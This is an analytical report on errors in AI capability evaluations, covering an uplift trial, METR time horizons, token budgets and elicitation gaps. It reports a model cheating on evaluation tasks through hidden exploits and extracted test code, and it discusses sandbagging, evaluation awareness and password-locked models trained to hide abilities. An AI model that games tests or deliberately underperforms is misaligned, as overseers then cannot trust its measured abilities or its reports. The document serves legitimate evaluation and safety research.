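*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models of the time, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

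Four people in the group with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These results don't show that models give novices no help, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's rate or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

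The trial had too few successes to support a stronger conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the internet group's rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

Other results from the same trial point towards some benefit. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members reached the step. Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It estimated that access to AI models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They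 chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less trust than the main outcome. The interval also includes 1, so the analysis does not establish that AI models help.

Whether the trial supports a safety case depends on how much help would be dangerous. The pooled estimate has an upper limit of 2.62, so it gives some support to a safety case that could tolerate a threefold increase in novices' success, but not to one that could tolerate no more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues add that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk, since models and people's skill in using them have continued to improve. By a standard approximation, a new trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6%.

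## Which errors remain however many tests are run?

Recruiting four times as many novices would narrow the interval around the biology trial's result, but it would not reveal a fault that affected every participant, such as an unsuitable chat interface. Evaluators have to look for such systematic errors one by one, because each leaves different evidence. For an inability argument, errors that overstate ability are less worrying than errors that understate it, but they still matter because they can hide an understating error of similar size.

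In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) explain that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A model needs the capability to genuinely succeed at a test, but it may fail for many reasons other than lacking it.

### Errors that make a model look weaker

The most familiar cause is a weak prompt or scaffold. Evaluators can check for this by trying several prompts and scaffolds on practice tasks and seeing whether the score changes. METR now chooses its scaffold this way before running the main test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This never fully corrects the error, because nobody can try every prompt. Experiments that compare weak with strong elicitation give some idea of how much error remains.

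Missing tools and small token budgets are easier to find. Evaluators can compare the model's tools with those the threat actor would have, add what is missing and rerun the test. If a run hits its token limit halfway through a sensible plan, its score mostly reflects the limit, so METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. If it didn't, evaluators can fix the problem with a larger budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget they can afford, it is a lower bound on the model's ability, and they need to allow for the ability the test didn't show.

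Refusals also lower the score, and an attacker may be able to get round them by rephrasing the request or fine-tuning the model. Outright refusals are easy to see in the transcripts, but an attempt that falls short of the model's full ability is harder to recognise. The best correction is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. For an evaluation in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one.

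A broken test environment, such as one with a missing file, has the same effect as the truncation bug in the 50 exercises. Evaluators can find the fault by trying to solve the task by hand in the same environment, or by replaying a known solution there. They can then fix it and rerun the task.

Sometimes the environment works but the scoring rejects correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming benchmark, contains 500 real software problems and uses automatic tests to check whether the model's code solves them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points because of these tests alone.

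The rate is probably lower than 59.4% among the other 362 problems. OpenAI picked the 138 because models often failed them, and faulty tests are one reason models fail. An audit of frequent failures is also likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because models tend to pass problems with such tests. OpenAI did find an error that raises scores by other means, when it discovered that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

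Even a few faulty tasks can prevent an evaluation from showing that a model is highly reliable. METR (2026) notes that broken tasks could limit every model's score to 98%. No model could then appear 99% reliable, however good it was.

Sandbagging is the hardest of these errors to deal with. A model that recognises a test and has some reason to do badly can do so on every repetition, and its scores will look like those of a weaker model. Grey and Segerie cite research in which language models could be made to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks, so a normal general score does not rule out sandbagging. Evaluators can read the model's reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a test, and can check whether fine-tuning brings out ability that prompting did not. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its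 situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This removes one argument against sandbagging, though it is not evidence that the model sandbagged. METR adds that a future model with fewer visible faults might worry it more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Because the size of the error is unknown, evaluators cannot subtract it from a score, and a safety case can only allow for it.

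### Errors that make a model look stronger

When a model has trained on the test items, its score partly reflects memory. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, list this leakage among the causes of erroneously high benchmark results. Training on similar items can also raise a score. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, notes that the topics of METR's tasks are public and that the original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. A developer who trained on similar tasks could raise its model's results in that range, perhaps without meaning to.

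Evaluators usually check for leakage by comparing scores on public and private tasks. METR (2026) did this in March, in a study of its modelling assumptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stood out for solving several public research engineering tasks on every attempt, including one that its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR suspects instead that the model is good at optimisation problems like these. A gap between public and private scores can come from leakage or from a difference in content, so evaluators who drop the public tasks may remove evidence of real ability along with the error.

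Lenient graders accept wrong or inadequate answers. An automatic test checks only what its author thought of checking, and METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. Experts can measure this error by regrading a sample of passes and failures. Suppose that the grader accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. Then

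observed success rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If s is 90%, f is 10% and the observed rate is 26%, the true rate is 20%. The same equation covers tests that reject correct answers, for which s is low. It also affects the upper bounds for a model that never succeeds. If the grader accepts half of the correct answers and no wrong ones, a bound of 1% on the observed rate becomes 2% on the true rate. The correction assumes that s and f are the same for every task, so some uncertainty remains.

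Cheating inflates the score when evaluators count it as success. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. Deciding how to score confirmed cases is harder, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three time horizons for one model

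METR expresses ability at software work as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The length is the time that a skilled person needs, and has nothing to do with how long the model takes. METR estimates it for each of about 230 tasks, runs the model several times on each task, and fits the curve

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calculates a 95% interval with a bootstrap that resamples groups of related tasks, the tasks within each group, and the attempts at each task.

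In June 2026, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, some of the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden exploits that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally marks such runs as failures. Doing so gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Discarding the runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, almost seven times the upper end of the first interval.

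The bootstrap could not have revealed this. It shows how far the estimate would move with a different draw of tasks and attempts, but a run marked as a failure stays a failure in every draw. The interval from 5 to 40 hours therefore doesn't include any uncertainty about METR's scoring rule.

The effect was so large because the time horizon is very sensitive to results on the longest tasks. Rearranging the curve gives

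h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the success rate on tasks of length t. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. With that value, a time horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a 45% success rate on 16-hour tasks, 71 hours to 71%, and 270 hours to 84%. Relabelling about 40% of the runs on such tasks would multiply the time horizon by 24. (In a real fit β would change too, so this shows only the scale of the effect.) The suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and so any estimate beyond that is an extrapolation.

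None of the three scoring rules recovers the true value. Marking a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Nobody knows whether that is true, since the model did not have to, and it is the risky assumption for an inability argument. Marking the run as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show, although the exploit might be relevant evidence in a safety case about hacking. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. It would be better to close the loopholes and run those tasks again, perhaps with different instructions, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

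METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

### Modelling choices and human baselines

The March study covers several other choices, one of which was an outright mistake. A penalty on steep curves had made every fit slightly too shallow, and correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

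The choice of curve also affects the estimated time horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail trivial ones. These failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the time horizon. METR tested this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to about seven hours.

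METR is least certain about how long its tasks take humans. It calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest probably have overestimated lengths, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the lengths, recorded how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

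Adding tasks to an evaluation can narrow its uncertainty interval without removing bias. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 became much narrower, with its upper end falling from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the others. If its estimates for long tasks share a bias, adding more of these tasks will not remove it.

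METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, and its bootstrap does cover this. It also notes that reasonable modelling choices mostly keep the result inside the interval. However, most of the alternatives it tried lower the time horizons of the best models, so their effects do not cancel out as random errors would. Dropping the public tasks and adjusting for noise together reduce Opus 4.6's time horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, near the bottom of an interval that runs from 5 to 66 hours. Because each of these corrections makes the model look safer, a developer writing an inability argument has a reason to adopt them all, and less reason to look for corrections that would raise the estimate.

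Human baselines can be wrong in either direction. A model looks more capable if the people in the baseline are slow or poorly motivated, and less capable if they are unusually skilled. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its testers knew less about each task than a professional doing similar work would. But it also leaves out failed attempts, and counting them would lengthen the times. It uses the geometric mean, and the ordinary mean would give times about 25% longer. Evaluators can recalculate the results under a different convention for failed attempts or averaging, but they usually have to widen the uncertainty to account for differences in skill or context.

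The time a task takes humans is also an uneven scale for measuring models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

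### Proxy tasks and real work

A proxy task can be easier or harder than the activity it stands for. METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a program. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, emphasises other differences that METR had listed: the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few limit resources or penalise mistakes. All of these differences make the tasks easier than real work. But benchmark developers also prefer tasks that current models cannot do, as METR acknowledges, and this could make a suite too hard. A capture-the-flag exercise might also be too hard, because its target is fixed, whereas a real attacker can look for the weakest one.

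Records of real work can show whether a test suite overstates or understates what a model can do. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR had estimated from its test suite that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, would succeed about as often on 12-hour tasks. OpenAI's figure is an average across types of work, with success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models.

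Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares task lengths at 80% success and finds a larger gap, with METR-style time horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The size of this gap is doubtful because the METR-style figures are extrapolated from a general capability index, Naam adjusted OpenAI's number himself, and specialists can be up to ten times faster than the general programmers behind METR's task lengths. The claim that the proxy tasks are easier than real AI research still seems well supported. Nobody has comparable records for attacks on power grids, so a safety case about such attacks can't apply the same correction and has to allow for an error in either direction.

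METR's suite has also become too easy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model solves and tasks it fails to set lower and upper bounds on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why its interval reaches 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) relied on five tasks, including difficult ones in AI research, and did not try to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

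METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks help measure the upper end of the scale, and open-ended ones reduce the gap between proxy and real work, but they need human graders, whose leniency or strictness is a further source of error.

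In the table, "correct" means fixing the fault and repeating the test, or adjusting the score. "Add uncertainty" means widening the stated range to account for faults that nobody could fix.

| Source of error | Effect on apparent capability | How evaluators can detect it | What a safety case should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts or scaffold | Understates | Try alternatives on practice tasks | Both |
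| Missing tools | Understates | Compare with the threat actor's tools | Correct |
| Small token budget | Understates | Check whether the score rises with the budget | Correct; add uncertainty if it is still rising |
| Refusals | Understates | Read transcripts; test a version that does not refuse | Correct |
| Broken environment | Understates | Replay a known solution | Correct |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Understates | Have experts review failures | Both |
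| Sandbagging | Understates | Read the model's reasoning; fine-tune it | Add uncertainty |
| Training on test items | Overstates | Compare public and private tasks | Both |
| Cheating scored as success | Overstates | Flag and review suspicious runs | Both |
| Lenient graders | Overstates | Have experts regrade passes | Both |
| Proxy tasks unlike the real activity | Either | Compare with records of real work, if any exist | Add uncertainty |
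| Human baselines under different conditions | Either | Repeat with other people or conventions | Both |
| Choice of statistical model | Either | Fit reasonable alternatives | Correct mistakes; add uncertainty for the choice |

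## How large is the elicitation gap when it is measured?

Weak prompts, small token budgets and sandbagging all widen the elicitation gap, but nobody can measure it directly because nobody has observed the model's best possible performance. Researchers instead estimate it by comparing one model's scores under weak and strong elicitation, by plotting scores against elicitation effort and extrapolating the curve, or by hiding a known capability in a model and measuring how much of it elicitation recovers.

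### Weak and strong elicitation on one model

In 2024 METR compared a series of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The weakest GPT-4 agent used the base model, trained only to predict text, in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. METR then switched to versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, before improving the scaffold in three stages. It adopted OpenAI's chat format, then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and finally added a reward model. The reward model, a copy of GPT-4 trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on each of 195 fairly easy tasks in areas such as programming, system administration and question answering.

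The raw model succeeded at 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's training raised this to 30%, an improvement about as large as the one METR saw when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own work on the scaffold added eight points, for a score of 38%, and this gain was not statistically significant. The last two scores each had a 95% interval of six points either way. If their errors were independent, the interval for the gain would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, so the true gain could be nothing or twice what METR saw. (Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval.)

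METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve much on a model that has already had competent training for agent work, though it still expected substantial headroom. Its estimates may be too high because it chose tasks that agents of roughly this strength could sometimes do, which exaggerates the differences between such agents, and because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. They may also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The models are long out of date, but the study shows how much the gap depends on where the comparison starts, since it was 33 points from the raw model and eight from the trained one.

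An unsuitable scaffold can still greatly lower a current model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and its score takes account of how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026 its maintainers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, also called harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The best score was 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. These two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting.

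| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

For the same model and the same games, the gap is 36 points at one setting and 80 at another. The scores in the third column are so close to 100% that the benchmark has little room to show further improvement.

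OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had traced the problem in July, using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

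OpenAI uses both settings in its products, so an attacker using those products would get them without trying. A test of dangerous capabilities with a similarly bare harness would therefore understate what an ordinary customer can do. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can compare models under identical conditions. Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of result. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's coverage had put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

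Comparisons like these measure the difference in results between two existing methods. A careful developer would report the stronger result in a safety case, and would then need to know how much higher a better method could score, which the comparison does not directly measure.

### Gaps in units of training compute

Eight points on one benchmark can represent a much larger improvement than eight points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C, then measure it again with an enhancement such as a new tool or prompt. They estimate C′, the computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score. Then

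compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples is a mathematics model that generates many solutions, from which a second model, called a verifier, chooses one. Training the verifier on human checks of every step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Without this change, a model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher. If accuracy rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

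Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey were equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and some to using more than 20 times. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* puts such improvements at between 5 and 20 times, but the survey set no upper limit, and many of its figures are lower bounds. Any fine-tuning the enhancements needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

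Davidson and colleagues relied on published papers rather than running their own experiments, and the researchers behind those papers may have picked benchmarks that favored their techniques. A large compute-equivalent gain can also mean that extra training compute barely raises scores on that benchmark. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, their formula gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a set of mathematics problems, and they concede that some of these estimates look implausibly high. The gain also changes with the size of the model. Asking a model to reason step by step, for instance, usually helps large models more than small ones, so evaluators can't assume that a factor of 5 or 20 from 2023 applies to a 2026 model.

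An evaluator also cannot estimate the combined gain from several enhancements by multiplying their separate gains. The survey includes results from AlphaCode, a programming model. As its developers added six techniques one after another, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps slightly lowered it. Two researchers working with SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, who sign as Eli and Joel, tried to project how compute-equivalent gains grow as people invent new enhancements. They concluded that the data were insufficient and listed how well enhancements combine as a priority for new experiments.

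### Plotting gains against effort

The effect of a larger token budget is easier to extrapolate than a history of inventions, because an evaluator can raise the budget in steps and run the same agent each time. In METR's 2024 study, success levelled off by 500,000 tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. AISI gave its agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and they solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

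Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so that each doubling added about the same number of points:

success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of 4.6 doublings. If that trend continued, the model would reach 50% at roughly 650 million tokens. AISI's most expensive runs at the 50-million limit cost less than $60. At that price, a run of 650 million tokens would cost less than $800, which is within the $1,000 budget of the data analyst in the cyber template.

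The line may not continue, and it has to flatten before it reaches 100%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other fields in July 2026. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

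The scaffold can also cause a plateau. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and AISI's agents could use tens of millions of tokens because a compaction tool summarised their earlier work. An evaluator without such a tool might have seen the curve flatten and wrongly concluded that the model had reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paper behind the July results, used budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens with compaction and allowed the model up to 999 answers in one run. Its scores are therefore closer to success within a budget than to average success per attempt, and they apply best to an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked.

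Small token budgets lower measured performance most on the longest tasks. In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. One of AISI's practice networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased AISI's estimate of the best current models' time horizon, the length of cyber task they complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI had used the 2.5-million-token budget for its headline chart of cyber time horizons.

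Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the elicitation gap grows if the token budget stays fixed. In AISI's data for the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI also tested seven models on two practice networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get these gains. A safety case about unskilled attackers therefore can't assume that only experts could close this part of the gap.

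AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets and is trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, which it still lists as an open question. Even a perfect prediction would cover only the effect of using more tokens, not what a new tool, a private collection of vulnerabilities or a month of fine-tuning would add.

### Models with a known hidden capability

Testing an elicitation method requires a model whose true ability the tester already knows. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters to imitate a strong model whenever the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model otherwise. The tester can measure what the model is able to do with the password, then apply an elicitation method without it and check how close the score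 comes to the score with the password.

Suppose a locked model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 55% after elicitation. The method has recovered 45 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 90%, leaving a gap of five. Comparing weak with strong elicitation on an ordinary model cannot measure this remaining gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The abilities were writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts without the password. On the tasks that require longer answers, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of a correct option carries much less information than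 a worked solution.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model improved but stayed well below its true level, no matter how many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer.

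Training on examples from one locked subject usually unlocked other subjects that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked, sometimes even those with different passwords, but training on examples from a subject they had not locked had little effect.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a harder test of this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on certain evaluations unless they saw a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labelled all three honest models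 as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than identifying the sandbaggers. One correct demonstration from the evaluation restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on other tasks or against refusals did not, and prompting was unreliable. The demonstration sometimes improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. This matters less for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know what the model can do but not why it scored lower before.

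The result depends on having a correct demonstration. The blue team could use up to 16 from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under test. Evaluators of the strongest existing model must instead get demonstrations from human experts, who may not know the best way for a model to do the task. Taylor and colleagues also caution that they made only ten such models over two games, that the tasks all had clear right answers, and that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

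### Planted and natural underperformance

Clymer discusses this last worry in his essay for Redwood Research. In every stress test so far, somebody deliberately taught the model to underperform. A model that learned to underperform on its own might use a different mechanism, and fine-tuning might not remove it in the same way.

He replies that a sandbagging model reasons that it is under evaluation and should do badly. Because "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, he expects a few examples to be enough to teach it if dropping that reasoning improves the model's results in training, whatever made the model sandbag. If tests on a few very different kinds of planted underperformance all confirm this prediction, he thinks the theory deserves trust and the planted cases need not closely resemble real sandbagging.

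The evidence partly supports him. Greenblatt and colleagues got similar results when they changed the weak model being imitated, and when they replaced the password with a difference in formatting. In a toy experiment, they also unlocked small models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training, though this took two to four times as many examples as for models that had learned to hide it after their initial training. These variations are still much alike, since each trained a model to give worse answers unless it saw a signal. None involves a model that pursues a goal and resists the training.

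Clymer's second objection is harder to answer. A tester can confirm that elicitation has brought out a model's full ability only if someone already has a way to show that ability. The password provides this for a password-locked model. But a future model might have abilities that no known method brings out, so testers would have no standard to compare their results against. Clymer imagines a model that can learn on the job over a month, but whose developers can train it only on tasks that last days. The model could hide this ability, and the developers would have no way to train it to reveal it. He offers no solution, and concludes that such problems may add uncertainty to evaluations, especially of more capable models.

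The same limit applies in a milder form today. Greenblatt and colleagues designed their models to test whether elicitation recovers what the right prompt could already produce. Even a perfect score on that test would not show how much a better scaffold or a large fine-tuning run would add.

### Making elicitation experiments comparable

Two teams can report different gaps for the same model because they started from different baselines, tried different numbers of prompts or reported only their successes. In July 2025 AISI introduced a checklist to reduce such differences between its own teams. Under the checklist, researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They keep tuning tasks out of the final test, look for major failures such as a tool the agent can't operate, and work through the known prompting techniques. They report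 in a common format and include what didn't work. Readers can then compare the gain from the same technique across AISI's work on cyber, autonomy and criminal misuse, and see how many attempts it took to get the best result. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to judge what attackers with different skills and resources could get out of a model.

NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that works on AI evaluation, has since turned part of the checklist into advice for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, 70% to 80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. If they tune and score on the same tasks, they may keep a prompt that happens to suit those tasks and overstate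 both the score and the gap. NAAIMES says scoring should stay the same for every model, but it allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

The split reduces a systematic error but increases the random error, because fewer tasks remain for the final test. Of 50 capture-the-flag exercises, perhaps 12 would remain. If the model fails all 12, with one attempt at each, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 22%, compared with 5.8% if it fails all 50. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with very many tasks can tune on a smaller share. For expensive agent tasks, it may be better to tune on cheaper tasks of the same kind and keep all the expensive ones for the final test.

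### When a gap carries over to another model

Measuring the elicitation gap separately for every model and risk would take a lot of work, so developers have a reason to borrow a figure from an earlier study. But according to AISI, current elicitation methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks, so a developer who borrows a figure has to justify why it applies.

A gap measured in an earlier study can serve as the allowance in a new safety case only if the weaker elicitation in that study matches the elicitation in the new test. METR's eight points are what better scaffolding added to a model that already had competent training and a working scaffold. They would be far too small an allowance for a test that discarded the model's reasoning after every action, as ARC-AGI-3's standard harness did. The stronger elicitation in the earlier study must also involve at least as much effort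 as the attacker in the new safety case could make, including the tokens that the attacker could afford.

If a gap measured on one model is applied to another, the two models should respond to elicitation in similar ways. Newer models make better use of large budgets, so a gap measured on last year's model is probably too small for this year's. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The tasks also need to be similar, above all in whether the agent can check its own work. A gap measured on capture-the-flag exercises, where success is obvious, may be too large for advice on growing a pathogen, where the model gets no feedback until someone tries the advice in a laboratory.

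Even when all of this holds, the result depends on whether the gap is expressed in percentage points or as a change in odds. METR's scaffold work raised success from 30% to 38%. If a developer applied that gap to a model that scores 2% on another test, adding eight percentage points would give 10%, but multiplying the odds of success by 1.43 would give only 2.8%. Both calculations reproduce METR's result exactly, yet a danger threshold of 5% would fall between their estimates for the new model.

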